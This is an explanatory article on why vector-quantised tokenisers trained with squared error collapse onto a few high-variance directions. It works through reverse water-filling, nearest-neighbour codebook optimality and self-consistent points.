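# Why vector quantisers trained on squared error discard low-variance directions: a rate-distortion account

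## Quantised bottlenecks, squared error and directions of variance

Vector quantisation is a lossy compression method that replaces each vector in a data set with the nearest entry, or codeword, in a finite list called the codebook. In machine learning it is used mainly in tokenisers, neural networks that turn images or sound into sequences of whole numbers so that a model built to predict text can predict pictures or speech in the same way. Many tokenisers descend from the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*.

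One such descendant is the audio tokeniser *WavTokenizer* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). In its standard form it turns each second of sound into 75 vectors of 512 numbers and replaces each vector with one of 4,096 codewords of the same length. In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) trained this system on recorded speech and found that all 4,096 codewords were in use, yet four directions out of 512 accounted for 99% of the variation among them. The number of codewords does not explain this, since 4,096 points can easily spread over 512 dimensions. *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect "dimensional collapse" and reports that the codewords typically occupy only four to ten dimensions.

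### From an image to a list of integers

A VQ-VAE has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a network that maps an input x to a set of vectors, the latents. For an image they form a grid, with one latent for each region; for sound there is one latent for each short stretch of time. The quantiser compares each latent z with the K codewords e₁, …, e_K and passes on the nearest:

$$z_q = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|^2 .$$

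The decoder, a second network, builds a reconstruction x̂ from the codewords alone. Given the codebook, each integer k determines its codeword e_k, so the integers contain all the information that passes through the bottleneck.

In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues reduced colour images of 128 by 128 pixels to grids of 32 by 32 integers, using a codebook of 512 entries. Each integer takes 9 bits, so a grid is about 43 times smaller than the raw pixels, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. The team then trained a separate network to learn which integers tend to follow which. Sampling from that network gives a new grid, which the decoder turns into a picture. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, to model the integers, usually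 with 1,024 codewords and sequences of 256 integers. Their tokeniser is called VQGAN.

The integers can encode more than surface detail. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model to represent each second of speech with 25 codewords from a set of 128, without giving it any information about language. When they labelled each codeword with the phoneme that most often went with it, the labels were right 49.3% of the time, against 7.2% for random latents. For audio language models, the length of the sequence also matters. DAC, an earlier codec, uses 900 integers per second from nine quantisers in series. WavTokenizer uses 40 or 75 from a single quantiser, which a language model can take in directly, one after another.

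### The training loss

The nearest-neighbour rule gets in the way of gradient descent. Training requires the derivative of the output with respect to z, but a small change in z almost always leaves the same codeword nearest, so the derivative is zero. (On the boundary between two codewords it does not exist.) VQ-VAEs get round this with the straight-through estimator. On the forward pass the decoder receives z_q as usual. On the backward pass the training code copies the gradient at z_q across to z, as if the quantiser had left the latent unchanged. In practice a programmer writes the quantiser's output as

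$$z + \mathrm{sg}[\,z_q - z\,],$$

where sg, the stop-gradient, marks a quantity that differentiation treats as constant. The expression equals z_q in value and has the derivative of z.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the gradient-copying trick to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls it "clearly a biased estimator". It works well enough that most VQ-VAEs rely on it. In *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show that, under a local smoothness condition, the squared discrepancy between the copied gradient and the gradient at the original latent is at most of the order of ‖z − z_q‖². The bound is therefore loosest where the quantisation error is largest.

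With squared error on the output, the full loss is

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \;+\; \|\mathrm{sg}[z]-z_q\|^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}[z_q]\|^2 .$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the decoder and, through the straight-through estimator, the encoder. The middle term trains only the codewords, moving them towards the latents assigned to them. The last term, the commitment loss, has weight β and pulls each latent towards its assigned codeword. Van den Oord and colleagues added it because nothing else fixes the scale of the latent space, so the latents can grow without limit if the codewords are updated more slowly than the encoder. They set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference to their results.

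The commitment loss acts on every coordinate of the latent, including any in which the codewords barely differ. In such a coordinate, the nearest codeword has nearly the same value whatever the input, so pulling the encoder's output towards it tends to remove any variation the encoder had put there. Whether that variation survives depends on the strength of the opposing gradient from the reconstruction term.

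Most implementations now drop the middle term and compute the codewords directly. For a fixed group of latents, the single point with the least total squared distance to them is their average, which is also the update step of the k-means clustering algorithm. Training supplies only one batch of latents at a time, so the program keeps a running count N_i and a running sum m_i for each codeword:

$$N_i \leftarrow \gamma N_i + (1-\gamma)\,n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \gamma m_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_j z_{i,j}, \qquad e_i = m_i/N_i .$$

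Here n_i is the number of latents in the batch assigned to codeword i, and the z_{i,j} are those latents. With γ at 0.99, the value that van den Oord and colleagues recommend and WavTokenizer uses, each new batch has a weight of one hundredth, and its influence fades over a few hundred batches. If no latent is assigned to codeword i, N_i and m_i shrink by the same factor, so e_i stays where it is, perhaps permanently. When a codeword goes several batches without a latent, Ji and colleagues treat it as dead and move it to the position of a random latent from the current batch.

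### Variance along a direction

Suppose the latents had only two coordinates. Plotted on paper, with their average at the origin, they might form an elliptical cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The variance of a coordinate is the average of its square. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average of their product, and it is positive here because they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix holds all of these numbers, for instance

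$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cloud has a variance of 9 along its long axis and 1 across it, even though the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the two coordinates, are equal.

For any unit vector v, the variance along v is

$$v^\top \Sigma v = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v\cdot u_i)^2 ,$$

where the u_i are the eigenvectors of Σ, perpendicular to one another, and the λ_i are the matching eigenvalues. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the derivation. The formula is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no vector can beat the u_i with the largest one. That eigenvector is the first principal component. The second has the most variance among vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on down. With more coordinates the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and the first principal component is its longest axis. From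 here on, "direction" means one of these axes, and its variance is its eigenvalue.

By Pythagoras, squared distance is the sum of separate contributions from perpendicular axes, so the average squared distance of the dots from the origin is 9 + 1 = 10. If every dot moves to the nearest point on the long axis, the average squared error is 1; if every dot moves to the nearest point on the short axis, it is 9. Erasing a direction therefore adds squared error equal to its variance, regardless of what the direction encodes. Losing a latent direction that separates two similar words adds the same error as losing one of equal variance that tracks microphone hiss.

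### Bits, dimensions and utilisation

A quantiser with K codewords has K possible outputs, so each output carries at most log₂ K bits of information, wherever the codewords are placed. For 4,096 codewords, the limit is 12 bits. The information in the output is at most its entropy, −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of latents assigned to codeword k. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) explains entropy as average surprise. Entropy reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all codewords are equally common. Here, a quantiser's rate means log₂ K bits per vector. WavTokenizer uses 12 bits per vector and 75 vectors a second, which gives 900 bits per second.

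If 12 bits were spread evenly over 512 directions, each direction would get about a fortieth of a bit. Doubling the codebook adds one bit to the total. A bottleneck of this kind therefore cannot record all 512 coordinates with any precision, but the bit count alone does not determine whether it should record four coordinates finely or forty coarsely.

To say how many directions a set of vectors occupies, Zhao and colleagues sort the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 99% of the total:

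$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \min\Big\{\,m : \frac{\sum_{i\le m}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i} \ge 0.99 \Big\}.$$

The effective dimension is the smallest number of directions that together hold at least 99% of the variance. One can compute it for the latents or for the codewords, and the two values may differ. The elliptical cloud above has effective dimension 2, since its long axis holds only 90% of the variance. If the variance across that axis were 0.05 instead of 1, the effective dimension would be 1. The 99% cut-off is a convention. In a 512-dimensional space, an effective dimension of four means that the other 508 directions together hold at most 1% of the variance, not that they are empty. That 1% is negligible in terms of squared error, but it may still matter to a listener.

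Codebook utilisation, by contrast, is the share of codewords that are the nearest to at least one latent. For years it was the main measure of a codebook's health, with good reason, because unused codewords are wasted. When Ji and colleagues enlarged WavTokenizer's codebook, utilisation fell from 100% at 4,096 codewords to 68% at 8,192 and 27% at 16,384. But full utilisation is weak evidence of a good codebook. It does not even show that the codewords are used evenly. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) illustrates this with two codebooks, both at 100% utilisation, that score 10.00 and 1.02 on a measure of evenness whose minimum is 1; the second assigns nearly all latents to one codeword.

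Fang and colleagues prove more generally that if K codewords cannot reproduce the data exactly, then under mild conditions the codebook with the least squared error uses every codeword, because an unused one could always split some group of latents and reduce the error. But a codebook can use every codeword without minimising the error. In the two-dimensional cloud, a row of codewords along the short axis can reach full utilisation while capturing none of the variance of 9 along the long axis. A high effective dimension is also weak evidence by itself that a codebook encodes the data well, because codewords that start at random positions and are never assigned a latent stay scattered, raising the dimension while carrying no information. Zhao and colleagues observed this in some of their runs without a commitment loss.

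### Two squared errors

"Squared error" can refer to two quantities in a VQ-VAE. The latent error, ‖z − z_q‖², is the squared distance between a latent and the codeword that replaces it. It determines which codeword the quantiser picks and where the codewords settle, and it is the quantity in the commitment loss. The output error compares x with x̂, and it trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. We use "distortion" on its own to mean the average latent error.

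A direction's variance can be a poor guide to its importance for the output. Suppose the decoder multiplies the short axis of the elliptical cloud by ten and leaves the long axis unchanged. Erasing the short axis then adds 1 to the latent error and 100 to the output error, while erasing the long axis adds 9 to both. Output error would be far lower if the quantiser used its bits on the short axis, but the nearest-neighbour rule depends only on latent distances. If the encoder instead stretched the short axis tenfold and the decoder stopped amplifying it, variance would match importance. Because latent variances are learned, a network could in principle give every useful direction enough variance to survive quantisation. It would have to learn this from the straight-through gradient, while the commitment loss pulled latents back towards codewords that do not yet vary in those directions.

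Changing the output loss does not remove squared error from the quantiser. In VQGAN, Esser and colleagues replaced squared error on pixels with a perceptual loss, which compares features that another trained network extracts from the original and the reconstruction. They also added an adversarial loss, which uses a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real images. The quantiser still picks the nearest codeword in latent space. WavTokenizer likewise trains its output with spectrogram and adversarial losses, and adds a plain squared error between latents and codewords. This is still normal practice. *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), an image tokeniser that divides its latents in an unusual way, keeps the VQGAN losses and the nearest-neighbour lookup. The speech codec *ESDCodec* (2026) builds its codebook from a frozen random matrix and a learned projection, but also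 picks the codeword at the smallest squared distance.

The squared error that matters for the four-dimensional codebook is therefore mainly the one in latent space, which raises three questions. The first is what an ideal 12-bit bottleneck would do with directions of unequal variance. For Gaussian data, reverse water-filling gives the exact answer. If the ideal bottleneck would also ignore most directions, using only four dimensions out of 512 might not be a fault. The second question is how close a finite codebook of K points with nearest-neighbour assignment can come to this ideal. The third is whether training finds the best available codebook, since it may lose directions that 12 bits could have kept.

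## How the best possible channel divides a fixed number of bits

To find how an ideal bottleneck would divide 12 bits among 512 directions, information theorists consider every rule, random or not, that replaces a latent z with a z_q carrying at most R bits of information about z. A codebook with 2^R entries is one such rule, so its error can't be lower than that of the best rule. For Gaussian data, one can work out the best rule by hand, and it often gives some directions no bits at all.

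### Mutual information and the distortion-rate function

The phrase "R bits of information about z" needs a definition. For a quantity with probability density p, the differential entropy h(z) = −∫ p(z) log₂ p(z) dz measures how uncertain its value is, much as entropy does for a choice among codewords. Write h(z | z_q) for the average uncertainty about z that remains for someone who knows z_q. The mutual information is the difference:

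$$I(z;z_q) = h(z) - h(z\mid z_q).$$

The mutual information between z and z_q is zero when they are independent, and it grows without limit as z_q comes to determine a continuous z exactly. It is also symmetric, so for a quantiser it is at most the entropy of z_q, which is at most log₂ K bits. If z_q records only the sign of a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the mutual information is 1 bit, however finely the number varies.

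The distortion-rate function is the least average squared error that R bits allow:

$$D(R) = \min_{p(z_q\mid z)\,:\; I(z;z_q)\le R} \mathbb{E}\,\|z-z_q\|^2 .$$

The minimum runs over all conditional distributions of z_q given z. Any codebook of K entries corresponds to one of these distributions, with at most log₂ K bits of mutual information, so D(log₂ K) is a lower bound on its error. Zhao and colleagues replace the codebook with this ideal channel in their model of training, because the coupled motion of K codewords is too hard to analyse directly. Cover and Thomas (1991) show in *Elements of Information Theory* that codes can come arbitrarily close to the bound D(R) by encoding long blocks of samples together, though a codebook that encodes one vector at a time generally does worse.

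### One Gaussian component

For a single Gaussian number with variance λ, the answer is

$$D(R) = \lambda\,2^{-2R}.$$

The proof takes one line of algebra and two facts about entropy. Let z_q be any replacement with average squared error D. Then

$$I(z;z_q) = h(z) - h(z-z_q\mid z_q) \;\ge\; h(z) - h(z-z_q) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\lambda) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e D) = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda}{D}.$$

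The opening equality holds because subtracting a known number shifts a distribution without changing its differential entropy. The first inequality holds because ignoring z_q cannot reduce uncertainty about the error. The second holds because the Gaussian has the largest differential entropy of all distributions with mean square D. With at most R bits available, D is therefore at least λ·2^(−2R). Both inequalities become equalities when the error is Gaussian and independent of z_q, and a suitable channel meets both conditions.

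Each bit divides the squared error by four, because it roughly halves the width of the range in which z may lie, and squared error is proportional to the square of that width. Engineers call this the "6 dB per bit" rule, as TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* notes, since a factor of four is about 6 decibels. With no bits, the best replacement for z is its mean, and the error equals its variance.

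### Several components

The source now has d independent Gaussian components with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. The running example has four, with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, so sending nothing leaves a total error of 21.25.

Any Gaussian latent has independent coordinates along its principal axes, so assuming independent components is less restrictive than it seems. Each component here is the latent's coordinate along one of these axes.

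Because the components are independent, the information about the whole vector is at least the sum of the information about each part. Cover and Thomas use this to reduce the problem to a choice of how many bits R_j to spend on each component. They fix the error and minimise the rate. Fixing the rate and minimising the error gives the same curve, and suits a codebook of fixed size better:

$$\text{minimise}\;\sum_j \lambda_j 2^{-2R_j}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j R_j = R,\;\; R_j\ge 0 .$$

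Attach a Lagrange multiplier μ to the total rate, and differentiate Σλ_j 2^(−2R_j) + μ(ΣR_j − R) with respect to R_j. Setting the result to zero gives

$$(2\ln 2)\,\lambda_j 2^{-2R_j} = \mu .$$

The quantity λ_j 2^(−2R_j) is D_j, the error left in component j. At the optimum, every component should therefore have the same error, θ = μ/(2 ln 2), whatever its variance.

Taken literally, this fails when bits are scarce. With 3 bits in the running example, the common error is 0.71, which exceeds the variance of component 4. That component's share of the rate would be −0.75 bits, leaving 3.75 bits for the other three. A channel can't carry negative information, and there is no point in accepting an error of 0.71 on component 4 when guessing its mean every time gives an average squared error of only 0.25.

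The constraint R_j ≥ 0 repairs the solution. For a component with no bits, the derivative need not vanish; it only has to be non-negative at R_j = 0, so that adding rate there brings no improvement. This condition (an instance of the Kuhn-Tucker conditions) reads μ ≥ (2 ln 2)λ_j, or simply λ_j ≤ θ. Since the total error is a convex function of the rates, any allocation that meets these conditions is a global minimum. The full solution is

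$$D_j = \min(\lambda_j,\theta),\qquad R_j = \max\!\Big(0,\;\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_j}{\theta}\Big),$$

with θ chosen so that the R_j add up to R.

This is reverse water-filling, and θ is the water level. If each variance is drawn as a column, with a horizontal line at height θ, the part of a column below the line is error and the part above it is the variance that survives in the output. A column that does not reach the line is all error. The word "reverse" comes from a related problem, sending as much information as possible through several noisy channels with limited power. TU Berlin explains that the solution to that problem is to put power into the strong channels. In reverse water-filling, the distortion goes into the weak components instead.

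The result is much older than neural tokenisers. Claude Shannon had the formula for a Gaussian signal with a flat spectrum in 1948, and proved the general theorem on lossy coding in 1959. Andrei Kolmogorov took up continuous signals in *On the Shannon theory of information transmission* (1956), and information theorists usually trace water-filling for Gaussian signals to that paper. Cover and Thomas's 1991 textbook explains it in two pages. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, leave the version for an arbitrary covariance matrix to the reader as an exercise. *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit* (Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, 2026) gives a compact proof that no scheme of rate R can beat the formula, stated for an error measure that weights some directions more than others.

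### Why weak components get nothing at first

The marginal value of a bit produces a sharp threshold even though nothing in the problem is discontinuous. Differentiating λ_j 2^(−2R_j) shows that a small amount of extra rate on component j reduces its error by (2 ln 2)D_j per bit, or about 1.39 times the error still remaining there. The next fraction of a bit therefore always reduces total error most when it goes to the component with the most error left.

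In the running example, the first bit goes to component 1 and reduces its error from 16 to 4, the variance of component 2. The next two bits are split equally between components 1 and 2, which reduces both errors to 1, the variance of component 3. The next three bits are split equally among the first three components, which reduces their errors to 0.25, the variance of component 4. After these 6 bits, any further bits are split equally among all four components.

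| K | Bits | Water level | Bits for components 1 to 4 | Errors left | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 16, 4, 1, 0.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 1, 0.25 | 9.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.25 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.25 each | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0625 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.0625 each | 0.25 |

With three bits, reverse water-filling leaves an error of 3.25. Splitting the bits evenly among the four components would leave 7.51, and putting all three on component 1 would leave 5.5.

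The rate at which a given component becomes active follows directly. Component m receives bits once the water level is below λ_m. The level falls steadily as R grows, so the changeover comes at the rate for which θ equals λ_m exactly. By then each stronger component i has received ½ log₂(λ_i/λ_m) bits, and component m has received none. It is therefore active when

$$R > R_m = \tfrac12\sum_{i<m}\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_m}.$$

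This gives ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit for component 2, ½(4 + 2) = 3 bits for component 3, and ½(6 + 4 + 2) = 6 bits for component 4. The elliptical cloud in the previous section has variances 9 and 1, so its threshold is ½ log₂ 9 = log₂ 3 bits. This is the rate of a three-entry codebook, and an ideal channel at that rate would still allocate no bits to the short axis.

The formula contains only ratios of variances, so if an encoder doubles the scale of all its latents, the variances and the water level all rise fourfold and the same directions stay active. Weaker components do not appear in the formula, so a long tail of low-variance directions does not affect the thresholds of the high-variance ones.

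While k components are active, the water level is

$$\theta = (\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_k)^{1/k}\;2^{-2R/k},$$

so doubling the codebook divides it by 2^(2/k). With one active component that is a factor of 4, and with two it is a factor of 2. With twenty it is only about 1.07. Bits buy less and less as they spread over more directions, even though spreading them is the best use of them.

The number of directions that 12 bits should cover depends on how fast the variances fall. If each variance is a quarter of the one before, as in the running example, the thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, so five directions are active. If the variances fall more slowly, with the j-th equal to 1/j, the threshold R_m is ½ log₂(m^m/m!) and nineteen directions are active, though 12 bits are barely enough to activate the nineteenth. If all 512 variances are equal, every direction is active from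 the start, and the 12 bits remove only 3% of the squared error.

Using only four directions would be ideal if, for example, each variance were ten times the next (any constant ratio from about 5.3 to 16 gives the same count). So the four dimensions that Zhao and colleagues found in WavTokenizer's codebook are not in themselves evidence of a fault. They aren't evidence of good design either, because the formula uses the variances of the latents, which the encoder has learned. If training has already shrunk the variance in most directions, reverse water-filling will assign them no bits. The calculation can therefore show whether a finished tokeniser's codebook suits its latents, but not whether the latents suit the data.

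### What the optimal channel does to a latent

The allocation of bits fixes the error in each component, but there is also the question of what comes out. For an active component of mean zero, the optimal channel shrinks the input and adds independent Gaussian noise:

$$z_{q,j} = c_j z_j + w_j,\qquad c_j = 1-\frac{D_j}{\lambda_j},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(w_j) = c_j D_j .$$

At K = 8, component 1 has variance 16 and error 1. Its gain c₁ is 15/16 and its noise variance is also 15/16, so its output variance is (15/16)²·16 + 15/16 = 15. For component 2, the gain and noise variance are both 3/4, and the output variance is 3. In general, the output variance is λ_j − D_j, the part of the column above the water line.

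The noise limits how much information the channel carries. Without it, the channel would only multiply z by 15/16, and a receiver could recover z exactly, which would take infinitely many bits. The mutual information is half the base-2 log of the ratio of output variance to noise variance. For component 1 this is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits, matching the table. The noise term stands in for the rounding error of a trained quantiser, which adds no random noise itself.

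Shrinkage places the output systematically too close to the mean because the output is the best possible estimate of z given what the channel has transmitted, and such an estimate varies less than z itself. We can write z_j = z_{q,j} + n_j, where the error n_j has variance D_j and is independent of the output z_{q,j}, so the variance of the output is smaller than that of z_j by D_j. Similarly, if each codeword in an ordinary codebook is the average of the latents assigned to it, the variance of the codewords plus the mean squared error equals the variance of the latents.

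An inactive component has D_j = λ_j, so its gain and noise are both zero and the channel outputs its mean for every input. In the running example at K = 8, the latents fill four dimensions, but the ideal output lies in a plane because components 3 and 4 are always zero. This is a kind of dimensional collapse, but here it is optimal and does not result from training or a stuck codebook.

An active component may still have too little variance to affect the effective dimension. At K = 1,024 all four components are active, and the output variances are 15.94, 3.94, 0.94 and 0.19. The last is less than 1% of the total of 21, so by the 99% rule the output has effective dimension 3, while the input has effective dimension 4. With variances of 1/j and 12 bits, nineteen directions are active but the output has effective dimension 15. A drop of a few dimensions between latents and codewords therefore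 does not prove that the quantiser has discarded any direction completely.

### What survives when the data are not Gaussian

Latents from a neural encoder are rarely Gaussian, so it matters which parts of this carry over. The total error does, as an upper limit. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that for a single variable of variance λ, whatever its distribution, the rate R(D) needed to reach error D satisfies

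$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda}{D} - \Delta \;\le\; R(D) \;\le\; \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda}{D},$$

where Δ is the relative entropy between the distribution and a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, a measure of how far the two differ. To get the right-hand side, feed the non-Gaussian variable through the same shrink-and-add-noise channel. The squared error depends only on the variance, so it is unchanged, and the mutual information is at most what it would be for Gaussian data. The same argument works for vectors. An ideal 3-bit channel can therefore keep the error at or below 3.25 for any distribution with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25 along its principal axes.

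The Gaussian is the hardest case, and other distributions may allow less error, by an amount that depends on Δ. For a uniform distribution, Δ is about a quarter of a bit, so the true minimum error is at least 70% of the Gaussian figure. For sharply clustered data, Δ can be very large, which makes the lower bound of little use.

The ranking of directions by variance is less reliable. Suppose the latent along one direction is 0 in 99% of cases and 1 in the remaining 1%, perhaps because it marks a rare feature. Its variance is 0.0099, but its entropy is 0.081 bits, so 0.081 bits are enough to remove the squared error completely, a reduction of 0.12 per bit. For a Gaussian direction of equal variance, the reduction is at most 0.014 per bit. Encoding the rare feature therefore removes about nine times as much error per bit, but a rule based only on variance would rank the two directions equally.

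The same pattern appears in general formulas for rates near zero. For Gaussian vectors, Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources*, find that removing a small amount of error ε takes about ε/(2λ_max) nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits and λ_max is the largest variance. Only the components with that variance receive any rate. Wang and Gündüz (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling*, derive a formula of the same form for data that fall into several Gaussian clusters, with λ_max replaced by a quantity that also reflects the tails of the distribution and is never smaller than the largest variance.

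Dependence between directions causes a different problem, because principal components are always uncorrelated but need not be independent unless the data are Gaussian. For points spread evenly round a circle, the angle alone determines both coordinates. Codewords spaced evenly round the circle therefore cut the error by a factor of about four for each extra bit, once there are more than a few codewords. Reverse water-filling treats the coordinates as two separate numbers to encode, with equal variance, so each extra bit only halves the error. Polyanskiy and Wu prove a general version for the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, where the rate needed for high accuracy grows as though there were d − 1 dimensions rather than d. If latents lie on a curved surface, counting active directions can therefore overstate how many quantities a codebook has to encode.

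Clustered data has no closed formula equivalent to reverse water-filling, but there are bounds. Wang and Gündüz explain that if each point's cluster label were available at both ends of the channel, the best code would apply reverse water-filling within each cluster, using the same water level for all of them. Without the label, the required rate increases by at most the mutual information between the point and its label, which is no more than 1 bit for two equally common clusters. Under such a scheme, a direction can receive bits in one cluster and no bits in another, which a single covariance matrix for the whole data set cannot represent.

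Wang and Gündüz also show that the upper bound is exact whenever the error per dimension is smaller than the smallest variance of any cluster in any direction. This happens at high rates, where every direction receives bits in every cluster. With a 12-bit bottleneck for 512-dimensional latents, most directions usually fall below the water level, so the exact result does not apply.

The zero allocations also depend on squared error being the only goal. Qian and colleagues add a requirement that the outputs be distributed similarly to the inputs, as a stand-in for realism in a reconstructed image. Outputs confined to a plane cannot meet a strict version of this requirement when the inputs fill four dimensions. They find that when the limits on squared error and realism both bind, every component receives a positive rate and has its own water level.

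## What a finite codebook with nearest-neighbour assignment represents

A codebook with two entries can transmit one bit about a Gaussian variable with variance 1. At one bit, the rate-distortion limit is a mean squared error of 0.25, but no pair of codewords gets below 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The best codewords are ±0.798, the means of the positive and negative halves of the distribution, and the remaining error is the variance within each half.

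A code must handle many numbers at once to get close to 0.25. For a block of a thousand numbers, the encoder would choose among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ codewords, each a list of a thousand values, which is still one bit per number. In this larger space, cells can be rounder, which shortens the average distance to the codeword for a given volume. A block of a thousand such numbers also nearly always has a length close to √1000, so the codewords need to cover only a thin shell. WavTokenizer and similar tokenisers choose each latent's codeword separately from the same K points, so they cannot reach Shannon's limit for Gaussian latents.

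For a single Gaussian variable with unit variance, the ratio of the best codebook's squared error to the rate-distortion limit grows with the number of points. Tarpey and Flury (1996), in *Self-Consistency*, list the best positions for two to five points. The mean squared errors are about 0.363, 0.190, 0.1175 and 0.080, and the corresponding limits are 0.25, 0.111, 0.0625 and 0.04, so the ratio rises from 1.45 to 2.

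### Two conditions for the best codebook

If the codewords are fixed, the best rule sends each latent to the nearest one, because that choice minimises the error for every latent separately. The rule divides the space into cells, one for each codeword, with flat boundaries halfway between neighbouring codewords. If instead the cells are fixed, the best codeword for each cell is the average of the latents in it:

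$$e_k = \mathbb{E}[\,z \mid z \text{ in cell } k\,].$$

Pagès (2007) proves in *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* that a codebook with the least possible error always exists, and that it satisfies both conditions. Lloyd's algorithm, also called k-means, alternates between the conditions, assigning each latent to its nearest codeword and then moving each codeword to the mean of its cell. Neither step can increase the error. Flierl explains in *Quantization* that in one dimension, the steps reduce to putting each boundary halfway between two neighbouring codewords and each codeword at the mean of its interval. A VQ-VAE has the nearest-neighbour rule built in, and its moving-average update is a running version of the averaging step.

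Tarpey and Flury call a codebook that meets both conditions self-consistent, and they call the K points with the least error principal points. Principal points are always self-consistent, but a self-consistent codebook may not have the least error. Pagès notes that a single variable with a log-concave density, such as a Gaussian, has only one self-consistent codebook of each size. Distributions in two or more dimensions usually have several.

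For the elliptical cloud with variances 9 and 1, one self-consistent codebook can have more than twice the error of another. Two codewords at ±2.39 on the long axis give an error of 4.27, while two at ±0.798 on the short axis give 9.36. In both codebooks, each codeword is the mean of its cell.

Lloyd's algorithm would stay at the worse solution if it started exactly there. It escapes after the slightest tilt. When a line through the origin divides a Gaussian cloud in two, and v is the unit vector perpendicular to that line, the mean of the half on v's side is

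$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\Sigma v}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}} .$$

Each round therefore multiplies the direction between the two codewords by the covariance matrix Σ. This is power iteration, which finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the elliptical cloud, a small tilt towards the long axis grows ninefold per round. With more than two codewords, a suboptimal arrangement can be stable, as an example with four codewords will show.

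### Codewords vary less than latents

The averaging condition fixes how the variance of the latents divides between codewords and error. Write z = z_q + n, where n is the error. Since each codeword is the mean of its cell, the average of n within any cell is zero, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[z_q n^\top] = \mathbb{E}\big[z_q\,\mathbb{E}[n^\top\mid z_q]\big] = 0 .$$

Codeword and error are therefore uncorrelated, and the covariance matrices add:

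$$\Sigma_z = \Sigma_{z_q} + \Sigma_n .$$

A covariance matrix has non-negative variance in every direction, so the codewords vary no more than the latents in any direction. The derivation does not require Gaussian data.

Adding up the variances over all directions shows that the distortion is the total variance of the latents minus the total variance of the codewords, a result Tarpey and Flury also prove. So for fixed latents, minimising squared error is the same as choosing the self-consistent codebook with the most variance. A direction in which the latents have variance λ can contribute at most λ to the codebook's total variance.

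The identity weights each codeword by the share of latents assigned to it. If codewords are weighted equally, the inequality can fail. The best four codewords for a Gaussian of variance 1 are at about ±0.45 and ±1.51. Weighted by use, their variance is 0.8825, which is 1 minus the error of 0.1175. Weighted equally, their variance is 1.24, more than the data's, because the two outer codewords are used less than half as often as the inner two. A spectrum computed from an unweighted list of codewords can therefore look broader than the distribution of the quantiser's output. During training, the identity holds only approximately, because the latents keep moving and the running averages lag behind them.

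### Which directions the codewords span

Codewords that satisfy both conditions may still span fewer dimensions than the data. *Principal Points and Self-Consistent Points of Elliptic Distributions* (Tarpey, Li and Flury, 1995) shows which subspaces are possible for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are concentric ellipsoids of the same shape, as they are for a Gaussian. If self-consistent points of such a distribution span a subspace of lower dimension q, then q of the principal components span the same subspace.

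Tarpey and Flury's version of the proof needs only averages and some matrix algebra. Let the data have mean zero. Let the columns of A₁ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the codewords' subspace, and let the columns of A₂ do the same for the directions perpendicular to that subspace.

All codewords lie in the subspace, so moving a latent perpendicular to it changes the squared distance to every codeword by the same amount. The choice of codeword therefore depends only on A₁ᵀz, the latent's position within the subspace. In an elliptical distribution, the average position outside the subspace is a linear function of the position inside it:

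$$\mathbb{E}[A_2^\top z\mid A_1^\top z] = B\,A_1^\top z, \qquad B = A_2^\top\Sigma A_1\,(A_1^\top\Sigma A_1)^{-1}.$$

Averaging this over the cell of codeword e_k gives B A₁ᵀe_k. But the cell's mean is e_k, which has no component outside the subspace, so B A₁ᵀe_k is zero for every k. The codewords span the subspace, so B is zero, and so is A₂ᵀΣA₁. The covariance matrix Σ therefore maps the subspace into itself, so some of its eigenvectors span the subspace.

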